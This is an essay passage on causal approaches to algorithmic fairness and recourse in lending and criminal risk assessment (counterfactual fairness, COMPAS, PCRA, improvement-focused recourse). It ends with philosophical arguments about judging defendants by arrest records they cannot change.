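Removing downstream features can make recourse harder in the simulation. Suppose that a person's total is $S$ below the cutoff. Under the first model, her easiest option is to change $X_1$ and $X_2$ by $S/3$ each, which is about $0.47S$ on the researchers' straight-line measure. If the third model weights its inputs as the true equations do, she has to change $X_2$ alone by $S/1.5$, or about $0.67S$. Recourse is then 41 percent harder for both her and her twin.

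The restricted models allow even this much recourse only because the researchers included a feature, unaffected by the protected attribute, for people to act on. Without it, no one refused by the third model could change their prediction, yet the individual gap would still be zero.

Real lenders may not have any features that aren't downstream of race. A lender who removed every downstream feature would probably lose salary and savings along with any arrest count. Neither the applicant who could have gained approval with a $10,000 raise nor her twin would then have any recourse.

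In practice, though, a lender can't observe individual terms and would probably recalculate them from each new application. Suppose discrimination lowers one group's salaries by $10,000 and the lender adds this amount back. An applicant who then gets a raise will appear to have a larger individual term, and her score will rise. Each extra dollar counts the same in both groups, so she regains recourse, and it is still equal to her twin's.

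This works because the effect of discrimination is a fixed amount. But in the earlier credit-card example, one group's incomes were twice as spread out as the other's. To recover the individual terms, the issuer would have to halve each distance from the average in that group, so an extra dollar would count as 50 cents. An applicant from the more varied group would again need a raise twice as large as her twin's. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that individual terms stay fixed.

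### Counterfactual fairness

The idea of replacing features with individual terms comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a prediction $\hat{Y}$ counterfactually fair if, for someone with features $x$ in group $a$,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid x, a\big)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$. The left side is the chance of prediction $y$ in her actual group. The right side is the chance of the same prediction for her twin in group $a'$. Any model that uses only non-descendants satisfies the definition, but Kusner and colleagues warn that there are often "few, if any" such features in the data.

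"Counterfactual Fairness" predicts the first-year grades of American law students using a survey of 21,790 people. It assumes that race and sex affect both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, which leaves no features that aren't downstream of them. One of its models therefore estimates an unobserved variable called knowledge, and another uses the part of each score that race and sex don't predict. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with every feature, including race and sex, and 0.894 without those two. It was 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the model using the unexplained parts. These increases are small, but the paper doesn't report the error from guessing the average for everyone, so it is hard to tell how useful any of the models was.

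Under this definition, a model generally can't use a raw arrest count, but it can use some of the information in that count. Kusner and colleagues discuss a city where police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily, and recommend modelling the differences in enforcement. Dividing Dana's 4 priors by her arrest rate gives 10 acts. At Ruth's arrest rate, those 10 acts would give Dana 2 priors, few enough for the treatment programme to free her.

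Whoever writes the equations decides how large this correction is. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable generally can't test such equations. For example, their analysis of 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014 models searches, arrests and the use of force as effects of race and one unobserved factor, which they label "Criminality". They say this model has no solid theoretical basis and is only an illustration. The danger is that an officer's habits or a precinct's arrest targets could easily end up in that factor.

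Individual terms don't have to describe the person. In another of the paper's examples, a qualified applicant gets a job unless the employer is prejudiced and she belongs to the disfavoured group. The employer's prejudice is one of her individual terms. A lender could refuse everyone who had applied to a prejudiced employer and still satisfy the definition, because each person's twin would have applied to the same employer.

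Counterfactual fairness also doesn't guarantee equal recourse. The credit-card issuer's original rule satisfies it, since each applicant and her twin get the same decision.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Removing every effect of race may be excessive if some of those effects are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) lets the modeller label features as resolving variables or proxies. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is the choice of department in a study of admissions at Berkeley, where women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A proxy is a descendant of the protected attribute that the modeller thinks should not affect the prediction, such as a name.

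The labels support two standards. Under the sceptical standard, every path from race to the prediction is objectionable unless it passes through a resolving variable, so prior arrests may stay only if the modeller labels them as resolving. Under the benevolent standard, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, so prior arrests may stay unless the modeller labels them as a proxy. Whether a feature is allowed can therefore depend on which standard someone chooses as the default.

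Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after the modeller has chosen the resolving variables, no statistical test can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor meets the sceptical standard. They construct two causal models that produce identical data. In one, race affects the outcome only through a resolving variable, and the best predictor uses that variable. In the other, the same variable is the sum of race and a symptom of the outcome, and the best predictor uses race directly.

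Labelling prior arrests as a proxy is more useful for recourse than it first appears, because the modeller can cancel their influence and keep the features they affect. In the paper's linear example, a proxy $P$ changes another feature $X$ by $\beta$ per unit, and the corrected score is

$$R = \lambda(X - \beta P)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the corrected feature. Suppose that each prior arrest reduces a person's annual income by $2,000. Ruth earns $36,000 with 2 priors, and Dana earns $32,000 with 4. A lender who adds back $2,000 for each prior would score both as if they earned $40,000. Either woman could still improve her score by earning more, and each extra dollar would count the same for both.

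The correction removes the harm done by the arrest record but not any other effect of race on pay. It also requires the lender to use the arrest count as an input, which might look worse to an auditor than leaving it out. If arrests affected no other input, leaving out the count would be enough.

The sceptical standard is harder to meet by removing features. Suppose race affects income partly through a resolving variable, such as choice of occupation, and partly through discrimination. To remove only the effect of discrimination, the lender has to use race as an input. Kilbertus and colleagues find no general method that works without race except removing income altogether, which would also prevent applicants from gaining approval by earning more.

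### Blocking particular paths in COMPAS

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) apply the labels to paths instead of features. A path-specific effect is the part of race's influence that passes along chosen arrows, and their method trains a model while keeping the forbidden effects within set limits. They tested it on the Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. "For illustration", they assumed that using prior convictions to predict reoffending was fair even if race influenced those convictions, and forbade only the direct path from race to the prediction.

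The unconstrained model predicted odds of reoffending 1.3 times higher for a Black defendant than for the same defendant had they been white, with convictions held at the level they would have had if white. The researchers limited this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, which reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Removing race instead reduced accuracy to 64.0 percent, a surprisingly large drop given that Plecko and Bareinboim found no statistically significant direct effect of race on recorded reoffending.

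This model keeps prior convictions because Nabi and Shpitser assumed that the path through them was allowed. They call the decision about which paths to forbid a "domain specific issue". For instance, hiring fewer women because of a strength test may be fair for construction work but not for accounting. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) points out that policing tactics can create a path from race to recorded reoffending through the number of prior arrests. Anyone who considers those tactics unfair has a reason to forbid the path that Nabi and Shpitser allowed.

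Forbidding a causal path from the protected attribute through an intermediate feature could also affect recourse. When Nabi and Shpitser's correction changes how their method models that feature, the prediction averages over the values the feature might take and ignores the person's own value. They accept this loss of information as unavoidable. If the feature is a lifetime count of convictions, a defendant loses no recourse, since she couldn't lower the count anyway. If it were income, a raise would no longer help her.

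*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) has a judge choose which paths to allow. In its hypothetical case, a court in Broward County considers which racial differences in features COMPAS may reflect. The court allows only racial differences in age and gender, under business necessity, a legal defence for practices that disadvantage a group but serve a legitimate need. Racial differences in prior offences therefore may not affect the predictions. The researchers then remove those differences from the data before making new predictions.

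*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) develops this kind of adjustment further. It maps everyone's data to a fictitious world without the group differences that someone has judged unjust, and compares people as they would be there. Its predictions are counterfactually fair in that world. Unlike ordinary counterfactual fairness, the method is also meant to produce fairness between groups.

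The size of any adjustment to an arrest record should depend on what the arrests were for. Dividing a Black defendant's marijuana possession arrests by 3.64, the national ratio of Black to white arrest rates for that offense, is at least a defensible estimate. Dividing her robbery arrests by the same number would remove most of them, even though, judging by victim surveys, unequal policing explains little of that record.

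## Features that predict and features that help people improve

Even a corrected arrest record is of little use to a defendant who wants to lower her score, because she needs a feature she can change. A court that wants less crime needs a feature whose change would reduce offending. It therefore matters whether a feature predicts the outcome, whether changing it would change the outcome, and whether the person can change it. Ordinary model training selects only for prediction, because it gives weight to any feature associated with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause.

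| Feature | Does it predict? | Would changing it change the outcome? | Can the person change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | strongly | mostly not, though a clean record may make it easier to find work | rarely |
| Employment | moderately | plausibly | often, with a willing employer |
| Drug treatment | recent drug problems predict weakly | if the treatment works | usually, if a place is free |
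| Unused credit accounts | they can raise a credit score | no | easily |

The last row comes from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, which describes loan applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. The lender's prediction becomes more favorable, but the applicants are no more likely to repay. Researchers call this gaming. They distinguish acceptance, meaning a changed decision, from improvement, meaning a change in the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that admits untested visitors if a model rates their risk of Covid as low. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is just as likely to be infected.

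Whether an action counts as improvement depends on how the designer defines the outcome. If a court's model predicts new arrests, a defendant can improve by moving to a street with fewer police, even if she offends as often as before. Moving would not count as improvement if the model predicted new offences instead.

### Static and dynamic risk factors

Criminologists similarly divide risk factors into static ones, such as age at first arrest, which cannot change, and dynamic ones, such as drug use and unemployment, which can. Rehabilitation programmes target dynamic factors, but these don't necessarily cause reoffending. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) call it an open question whether deliberately changing most of them would reduce reoffending, although they cite earlier research finding that treating substance abuse can.

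The study examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which American federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. Half of the PCRA's 18 points are for criminal history, a category that also includes being young. The study compared 33,074 Black and white people under federal supervision, matched by age, sex and offence, and followed them for at least a year.

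The table shows how accurately each part of the score predicts any new arrest. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Part of the score | Points | Accuracy | Share of the racial gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 9 | 0.71 | 66% |
| Employment and education | 3 | 0.62 | 28% |
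| Social networks | 3 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Substance abuse | 2 | 0.58 | −3% |
| Attitudes | 1 | 0.55 | 3% |
| Whole score | 18 | 0.73 | 100% |

Criminal history alone predicted almost as well as the whole score. Adding the four changeable parts improved prediction by only 0.02, and by about 0.01 for violent arrests. However, those parts still helped to predict violent arrests after the researchers controlled for criminal history.

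Among matched participants, Black participants scored 7.37 on average and white participants 6.23, and criminal history accounted for two thirds of the difference. Without matching, the gap was 1.9 points, and criminal history accounted for 73 percent of it. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest giving less weight to criminal history and more to factors that differ less by race, though they say it is unclear whether this would work.

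The dynamic factors do change. In earlier research that Skeem and Lowenkamp cite, 79 percent of high-risk people were unemployed at their first assessment and 49 percent at their second. Almost half of the high-risk group had moved to a lower risk category after an average of nine months. Some of this improvement may have happened without any help, because people assessed at an unusually bad time tend to look better later.

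A commentary from Marquette University Law School questions whether new arrests are a good measure of reoffending, since a long record can make someone a "usual suspect" for the police. Skeem and Lowenkamp rely mainly on arrests for violent offences because police have less discretion over them. That defence is reasonable for violence, but the typical person in their sample had a drug conviction. The commentary also warns against generalising from federal cases, which involve an unusual mix of offences.

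Results for one instrument also don't carry over to others. The PCRA slightly overestimated violent arrests among white people, while a review of PATTERN, another risk assessment tool, found that PATTERN's general versions still overpredict reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people (quoted in Sipes, *Risk Assessment Still Has Issues Regarding Race Disparities*).

### Forecasts and interventions

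A factor that adds little predictive accuracy may still be the one worth acting on. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues argue in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018) that the main ethical question about risk assessment is what it is used for, more than whether it is biased or accurate. Courts that use machine learning only to predict crime do nothing about the causes of crime, which may include the effects of the justice system itself. The researchers would instead use machine learning to find possible causes, study these with causal methods and choose interventions that reduce risk.

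A judge who has to decide today whether to release someone needs a forecast, even if nobody knows what would reduce the risk. Judges without a formal forecast make an informal one, and Skeem and Lowenkamp describe judges' intuitions as less consistent and less accurate than good risk assessment instruments. They report that Virginia used risk assessment to divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from prison without raising the crime rate.

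A forecast can also help decide who gets support. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then offer them support, with the aim of making the prediction wrong.

The reply establishes that courts need forecasts, but a court can't work out from a forecast alone how to help a defendant. Two defendants with the same score may need different help, such as a job for one and drug treatment for the other, and a third may be at high risk for reasons that no available programme affects. Courts need separate evidence about which interventions work, and the model that forecasts best may lack the features that would help them choose an intervention.

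### Why designers may prefer features that nobody can change

If people learn that a feature raises their score in a model, they may change the feature without improving the outcome the model predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after discovering that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The feature then becomes a worse predictor. A lifetime arrest count doesn't have this problem, because a defendant can't lower it even if she knows the model uses it.

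A designer who worries about gaming therefore has a reason to prefer features that nobody can change. If a model uses only such features, nobody can game it, but people who are refused also have no way to change the prediction.

Designers can keep features that are hard for people to change without improving. A degree usually takes real study, whereas software can fill a GitHub profile (a public record of someone's programming work) with daily activity. But removing every feature that people can fake may make predictions less accurate, since such features often predict well.

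A designer can also keep the features and move the cutoff. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows why a lender might do this. The lender in the earlier example requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. If everyone within $25,000 of the cutoff will follow advice to reach it, the lender can raise the cutoff to $250,000 and still approve exactly the same people as before. Everyone whose total was already at least $225,000 will reach the new cutoff, and nobody else will try.

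If the extra salary and savings make people more likely to repay, the lender gains from this. Otherwise, the only result is extra work for applicants. An applicant with $230,000 now has to find another $20,000 to get a loan she would have received anyway, and the applicant with $200,000 is still refused. The argument depends on the lender being able to predict who will act and shift the cutoff to match, but a lender with a simple linear score could come close to doing this.

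### Recommending actions that improve the outcome

The method in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* searches for the cheapest action that is likely to improve the outcome, whether or not it would change the current model's prediction:

$$\min_a\ \operatorname{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x\big) \geq \bar\gamma$$

Here $x$ holds the person's current features, $Y^{\text{post}} = 1$ means a good outcome after action $a$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the required probability, such as 0.95. The method only recommends changing causes of the outcome, since changing other features can't affect it. For the hospital visitor, it would recommend a vaccination rather than cough drops.

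As with other causal methods, tailoring the probability to one person requires the full causal model, which here must include an equation for the outcome. If only the causal graph is known, the method uses average effects on similar people. It then also requires that no unobserved variable influences both the features and the outcome, which is hard to check.

König and colleagues argue that both lender and applicant are better off when the advice improves the applicant's chance of repaying. If it doesn't, a lender who has promised to honour the advice has promised to make bad loans, and a lender who has made no promise may refuse the applicant again after she has followed it.

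An improved person still needs the model to recognise her improvement. Suppose that the average predicted probability after an action equals the true probability of a good outcome, $\gamma$, and that the model approves anyone above a threshold $t$. Let $\eta$ be the chance of approval. Approved people have a predicted probability of at most 1 and refused people of at most $t$, so the average $\gamma$ can't exceed $\eta + (1-\eta)t$. Rearranging gives

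$$\eta \geq \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With $t = 0.5$, the chance of approval is at least 90 percent when $\gamma = 0.95$ and at least 50 percent when $\gamma = 0.75$.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with a known causal model. In one simulation, an employer predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from signs of skill such as GitHub activity. Standard recourse methods recommended only that applicants improve their GitHub profiles, and almost none became qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which worked but took more effort. Models retrained on the same data were unlikely to accept people who had followed the standard recommendations, but they accepted nearly as many of those who had followed the new method as the original models had.

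The extra effort matters to people who can't manage it. König and colleagues acknowledge that gaming may be justified when a model's task is morally questionable. An applicant with a month to find work might also reasonably prefer a better GitHub profile to a four-year degree.

### How recourse can lower accuracy

Even advice that makes people better off can make a model less accurate. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for the most accurate possible classifier. The usual methods recommend the smallest change that would get a person accepted, so people who follow the advice end up exactly at the cutoff. People at the cutoff have a one-half chance of a good outcome, so the model is wrong about half of them.

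Suppose first that the changes are real, so that someone who reaches the cutoff has the same chance of repaying as anyone else there. The error rate then rises by

$$P(\text{refused and acts}) \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - P(\text{would have repaid} \mid \text{refused and acts})\right)$$

The most accurate classifier refuses only people who are more likely than not to default, so the error rate can't fall when they follow the advice and are approved. In the paper's example, the model refuses half of the population, and everyone it refuses follows the advice. The error rate rises from about 12 percent (which the paper rounds to 0.1) to 31 percent. If the changes are only gaming, it rises to 50 percent, because the lender now approves everybody and half of them default.

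In the first case, accuracy is a poor measure of whether recourse helped people. The same figures imply that the share of the population who would repay rises from 50 to about 69 percent. But the lender approves everyone, including the roughly 31 percent who will default, and defaulting can leave a borrower worse off than being refused.

On real data, the error rate usually rose. In one test on census income data, it rose from 21 to 30 percent for logistic regression but fell from 15 to 5 percent for boosted decision trees. Nobody in the data had followed any advice, so the researchers used another model to estimate what would have happened if they had. They suggest the exceptions arose where a model's refusals were little better than guesses.

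They conclude that recourse isn't suitable for broad adoption unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem depends on people stopping at the cutoff. If everyone who was refused in the example improved until they had a 95 percent chance of repaying, the error rate would fall to about 9 percent. Improvement-focused recourse with a high $\bar\gamma$ requires this kind of improvement, but it leaves more people without an action they can manage.

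### When advice stays valid after retraining

When an institution retrains its model, the new data may include people who acted on the old model's advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when the retrained model will still approve those people. They prove that, without unobserved common causes, the advice can stop working only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, or if the decision or the advice was based on such an effect.

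GitHub activity is partly an effect of programming skill, the outcome the employer wants to predict. If thousands of applicants automate their activity, it stops indicating skill. The retrained model then gives activity no weight, and the applicants are rejected again.

The second problem can affect even advice to get a degree. In the paper's example, half of the applicants have a degree, and autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across applicants. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one need more than 0.55. GitHub activity perfectly predicts who is qualified among applicants without a degree, but everyone with a degree is active. The employer approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified.

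People with a degree have a 55 percent chance of being qualified, so the employer approves them. It refuses only people with no degree and no activity, all of whom have autonomy of at most 0.55. If these people get a degree, only the roughly 18 percent with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, but the employer can't tell any of the new graduates from the others. Once the new graduates make up 20 percent of the training data, the average graduate's chance of being qualified falls to about 43 percent, and the retrained model refuses all graduates, including those who never needed advice.

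This example also shows that average effects can mislead. Across the whole population, a degree gives a person a 55 percent chance of being qualified. An adviser who knew only the causal graph could therefore recommend a degree, although it would help fewer than one in five of the people advised to get one.

Advice that targets only causes stays valid if either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the unobserved influences are redrawn before the next decision, as when a psychiatric patient's mood depends on the day's weather. The second is that they stay the same and the features provide the same information about them before and after the action. Many simple equations meet the second condition, including linear ones with a term added for each individual.

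Tests of the theory used simulated data and a causal model fitted to real college grades. Effects were set up to be easier to change than causes, so standard methods always recommended changing effects. In the grades test, acceptance among people who followed standard advice fell by nearly 80 percent after retraining on data in which a third of the records came from such people. Acceptance under improvement-focused advice didn't fall in any of the tests.

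Getting a job doesn't erase a lifetime arrest count, so a retrained model, unlike with GitHub activity, can still use whatever information it contains about a person. But the meaning of the count may change, because four arrests while unemployed may indicate something different from four arrests while holding a steady job.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) point out in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that real improvement doesn't guarantee approval when places are limited. An employer with ten vacancies hires only ten people even if a hundred applicants improve.

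### Planning for people's responses

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, published in July 2026, includes these responses in the training of the model. It assumes a linear score with weights $w$, a known linear causal model and costs that grow with the square of each change. The recommended action maximises the gain in score minus the cost:

$$a^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w$$

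The matrix $G_x$ contains the total effect of each feature on itself and every other feature. $C$ contains the costs. An immutable feature has infinite cost, so the recommended change to it is zero. People make larger changes when $\kappa$ is larger.

For the lender who counts salary plus five times savings, an extra dollar of savings adds 5 to an applicant's total. An extra dollar of salary adds 1 directly and, for someone who saves 30 percent of it, another 1.5 through savings. If salary and savings are equally hard to change, the formula recommends two extra dollars of savings for every extra dollar of salary.

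A person's own features $x$ don't appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same recommendation, whether they are one dollar or $100,000 below the cutoff. This makes the formula more useful for predicting how a population will respond than for advising individuals.

The developer then trains the model, estimates how people will respond, and retrains it on the result. The aim is a performatively stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. It may not be the most accurate model possible after people respond, but the paper proves that the two are close when responses are weak enough.

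The proof guarantees that retraining settles only when $\kappa$ is below about $10^{-8}$ on the paper's datasets, far below the values used in its experiments. Full retraining settled at every tested value of $\kappa$ on credit card records from Taiwan, but not at 5, 10 and 15 on simulated loan data. On both datasets, the stable model had a lower error after people responded than a model trained as if nobody would respond, and the difference grew with $\kappa$.

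The paper says that its approach reduces incentives for gaming, but the experiments don't measure gaming separately from improvement. The Taiwanese data contain no outcomes from people who followed advice, so the researchers used a logistic regression's predicted probability as the outcome. They then used a second regression to estimate each feature's effect on that probability, so a feature that merely predicts default counts as a cause of it. As described, the outcome is the probability of default, which would mean that applicants were trying to raise their risk of defaulting. The researchers presumably used the probability of not defaulting instead.

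The costs assigned to changing features are also odd. In the main Taiwanese experiment, the credit limit has the lowest cost, a tenth of that for repayment history. But a bank sets the credit limit, and the repayment history covers six months that have already passed. The results support planning for people's responses when the causal model is right, but they give little evidence about what credit card customers could do to improve.

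### Keeping arrests while advising on other features

A model can keep a predictive feature even when changing that feature wouldn't help people improve. König and colleagues (2021) give the example of an insurer that finds that minivan owners have fewer accidents because careful drivers tend to buy minivans. Buying one wouldn't make anyone drive more carefully. They propose that the insurer keep the feature in its model but recommend only actions that lower both the predicted and the actual risk. People who want to contest a decision would get a separate, complete explanation of the model.

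A court could treat prior arrests similarly. It could keep them in the score, advise defendants about work or treatment, and tell them separately how much their arrests counted. Whether the advice can succeed depends on the weights. Suppose that each prior adds $w$ points, finishing a programme removes $b$ points, and the court releases anyone who scores $t$ or less. The programme can free someone with $n$ priors only if

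$$n \leq \frac{t + b}{w}$$

In the court that judges Ruth and Dana, $w$ is 1, $b$ is 2 and $t$ is 1, so the advice works for people with up to three priors, but Dana has four. If the court lowered the weight of each prior to 0.75, the programme would be enough to free her, and Ruth would still need it.

The same limit could affect a real score, the PCRA. Its designers didn't intend it for release decisions, and Lowenkamp advises against that use without further research. But suppose a court did release people who scored 4 or less. In the matched sample, the average criminal history score was 4.74 for Black participants and 4.00 for white participants. Someone with five points for criminal history could find steady work, stop drinking and solve every other problem on the list, and would still score 5. She might have to wait until she turned 26 or 41, when the points for youth fall.

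The weight a model gives to finishing treatment can also misstate the treatment's effect, because an ordinary model estimates only how well finishing predicts reoffending. If judges send mainly high-risk people to treatment, those who finish may reoffend more than average even though treatment helped them. The model could then raise Dana's risk score for finishing.

The 2022 method by König and colleagues handles this with a separate predictor for people who have acted. It uses their features before and after the action, and the action's known effect. If treatment reduces Dana's chance of a new arrest from 60 to 30 percent, this predictor reflects the change even though her record is the same. If treatment reduces her chance only to 50 percent and the court requires 40, she stays in jail despite having improved, even if the predictor is accurate.

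Part of that remaining risk may come from policing. If treatment reduces both women's offending to one act over the period the court considers, Ruth's chance of a new arrest is 20 percent and Dana's is 40 percent. A court that detains people whose risk is above 30 percent would release Ruth and detain Dana, although both improved by the same amount.

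## Whether people should be judged by features they cannot change

If Dana and Ruth have improved equally, a court that detains Dana and releases Ruth may be treating Dana unfairly, even if it predicts new arrests correctly.

1. Institutions owe people a way to reverse serious decisions by acts within their control.
2. A model that gives enough weight to features people can't change denies them this.
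3. Where discrimination raised those features, the denial falls hardest on people whom others have already wronged.
4. Giving the features that much weight therefore needs special justification.

Under this conclusion, courts may count prior arrests, but they must give a good reason. The word "enough" matters because the court's original rule counts prior arrests against both women, yet Ruth still has recourse.

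### Agency over time

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) makes the best-developed case that people are owed recourse. People reach distant goals through a series of smaller ones. In the paper's example, someone trains for a certificate so that she can get a second job, save money and eventually go on holiday to Hawaii. Starting the training makes sense only if she can trust the later steps to work, or knows she can put things right if one fails. Algorithms and bureaucracies now control many such steps, and one bad decision can ruin the rest of a plan. The paper cites a New Jersey study in which 42 percent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45 percent of those couldn't find another.

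Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define recourse more broadly than computer scientists do, as a standing power to reverse unfavourable decisions across many possible situations, together with the knowledge that one has this power. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls such goods robust. Friendship is an example, because a friend favours you now and would still favour you if things went badly. Recourse in this sense benefits even people who never receive an unfavourable decision, because they can plan without fear of being stuck with one. The paper adds a version of this argument for followers of Kant, who base human dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

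This argument shows that people need to be able to plan, but recourse isn't the only thing that helps them do so. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, point out that people also plan better when they know which possibilities are closed. So Dana has a claim to be told, before she spends a year on the treatment programme, that it won't free her. The conclusion that something must be able to free her needs a further premise, that a person with no way out of jail has very little left to plan. That premise is plausible for detention, but a similar premise about a refused credit card is much less plausible.

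Advice doesn't help people plan if it soon goes out of date. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulated people who compete for a limited number of places and reapply after following advice. The advice stayed reliable in only a few of the settings tested, because other people improved too and new applicants kept arriving. A court has less excuse than an employer for rejecting someone who followed its advice, since releasing one defendant doesn't use up another's place.

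### Cases where nobody seems to be owed recourse

A doctor who tells a patient that his cancer will probably kill him within a year owes him honesty and care, but doesn't owe him a way to change the forecast. Now suppose a hospital uses a forecast to decide who gets its only liver. It chooses the patient who is more likely to survive the operation, and her odds are better partly because she is younger. The older patient loses his best chance because of his age, which he can't change, but the hospital doesn't seem to have wronged him.

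Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss a would-be pilot with poor eyesight, whose only recourse may be risky surgery. They doubt that suggesting surgery is humane, because someone who declines it may feel she has only herself to blame. They don't propose that an airline hire her anyway.

So institutions can't owe people recourse for every serious decision. But the court's decision differs from those about transplants and pilots. The hospital can't give one liver to two people, and a pilot needs good eyesight to fly. Detention takes away a defendant's existing liberty because of something she might choose to do, and an arrest record is only evidence about that choice. It is troubling to jail someone for a choice she hasn't made when nothing she chooses now could change the decision.

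Quarantine is a harder case because it is also coercive and an infected person can't end it by trying harder, yet most people accept it for dangerous diseases. But the infection is itself the danger, and the confinement ends when the infection clears, whereas a lifetime arrest count can never fall. The claim about recourse is therefore most convincing when limited to decisions that take away someone's liberty, or something comparable, because of what an institution predicts they will choose to do.

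### Past choices and present control

A defender of the court can reply that Dana did have recourse, since she could have chosen not to offend. Someone with three burglary convictions has little reason to object when a judge takes them into account.

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "control". Responsibility depends on control over how a feature arose, while recourse depends on control over what happens to it next. Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, repeats the objection that risk scores based on employment and marital status discriminate by "factors the defendant cannot control". Yet defendants can often change their employment status. Both views can be right, because many people did not choose to lose their jobs but can look for new ones. The reverse is true of a past burglary, which the burglar chose to commit but can't undo.

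Dana's responsibility for her ten acts can justify holding them against her, but not treating her worse than Ruth, who also committed ten. Responsibility is also an odd basis for a risk score, which is supposed to measure danger. If Dana deserved detention for her past acts, she would deserve it no matter how safe she had since become.

Philosophers also question how much blame a criminal record supports. Kelly (2021), in *Is blame warranted in applying justice?*, argues that the usual idea of just deserts exaggerates the moral meaning of criminal guilt and distracts from shared responsibility for social injustice. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the right to punish*, argue that injustice can undermine a state's standing to blame offenders. A state whose police treat Dana unfairly is badly placed to blame her alone for her record. But it may still have to protect other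 people from her, so losing standing to blame her doesn't settle whether it may detain her.

Even disadvantages that people freely choose to risk can be unjust, as Eyal argues in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*. For example, someone who stays on a heavily policed street to look after her mother knowingly risks being arrested more often, but her choice hardly makes the extra arrests fair.

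### Compounding an earlier injustice

Whether denying recourse falls hardest on people who have already been wronged is partly a factual question. The answer varies by offence, because unequal policing explains much more of the racial gap in drug arrests than in robbery arrests. There is also the moral question of why it should matter that someone was wronged, and not just that they are badly off.

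Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a reason not to compound injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if she takes it, or its immediate effects, as her reason for acting and so makes the harm worse. In the paper's main example, a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner abused her, and abuse victims are more likely to die. The insurer compounds the injustice, even though it didn't abuse Amy, because it bases her price on the abuse and adds a financial cost to her injuries. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge her the ordinary price, though she accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice.

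She distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice whose effects appear in accurate data. Either could raise someone's arrest count. If police arrest Dana more readily than Ruth for the same conduct, Dana's count exaggerates how much more she has offended than Ruth, and better measurement would help. But suppose that unjustly poor schools left Dana with few ways to earn a living, and she did commit more robberies. Her count may then be accurate, but a court that detains her because of it still adds to the harm her schooling did, even if it corrects for unequal arrest rates.

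A court can rarely know which kind of injustice, if any, produced a particular record. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to discount a record is stronger the more likely it is that injustice caused it. If we consider only injustice in policing, a court therefore has a stronger reason to discount a marijuana arrest than a robbery arrest.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks Amy's case troubles people because the insurer makes a badly off person worse off, and because it seems to accept the abuse by profiting from it. He then imagines a state that refuses a prisoner early release because of a personality test for propensity to violence. The prisoner scores badly because he was abused as a child. But the state would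 care just as much about the score in a world without child abuse, so it isn't using the abuse against him. On Eidelson's view, the state owes him what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible and equally dangerous.

Eidelson makes a similar point about criminal history, which he expects would predict reoffending even in a just society. That is probably true, but it applies to only part of Dana's record. With equal policing she would have two priors, and they would still help to predict what she does next. Her other two priors don't reflect any difference between her conduct and Ruth's. They help to predict a new arrest only because the police are likely to keep arresting her more readily. These two priors are useful to the court only because of the injustice, and Eidelson grants that there may be something wrong with exploiting an injustice this way.

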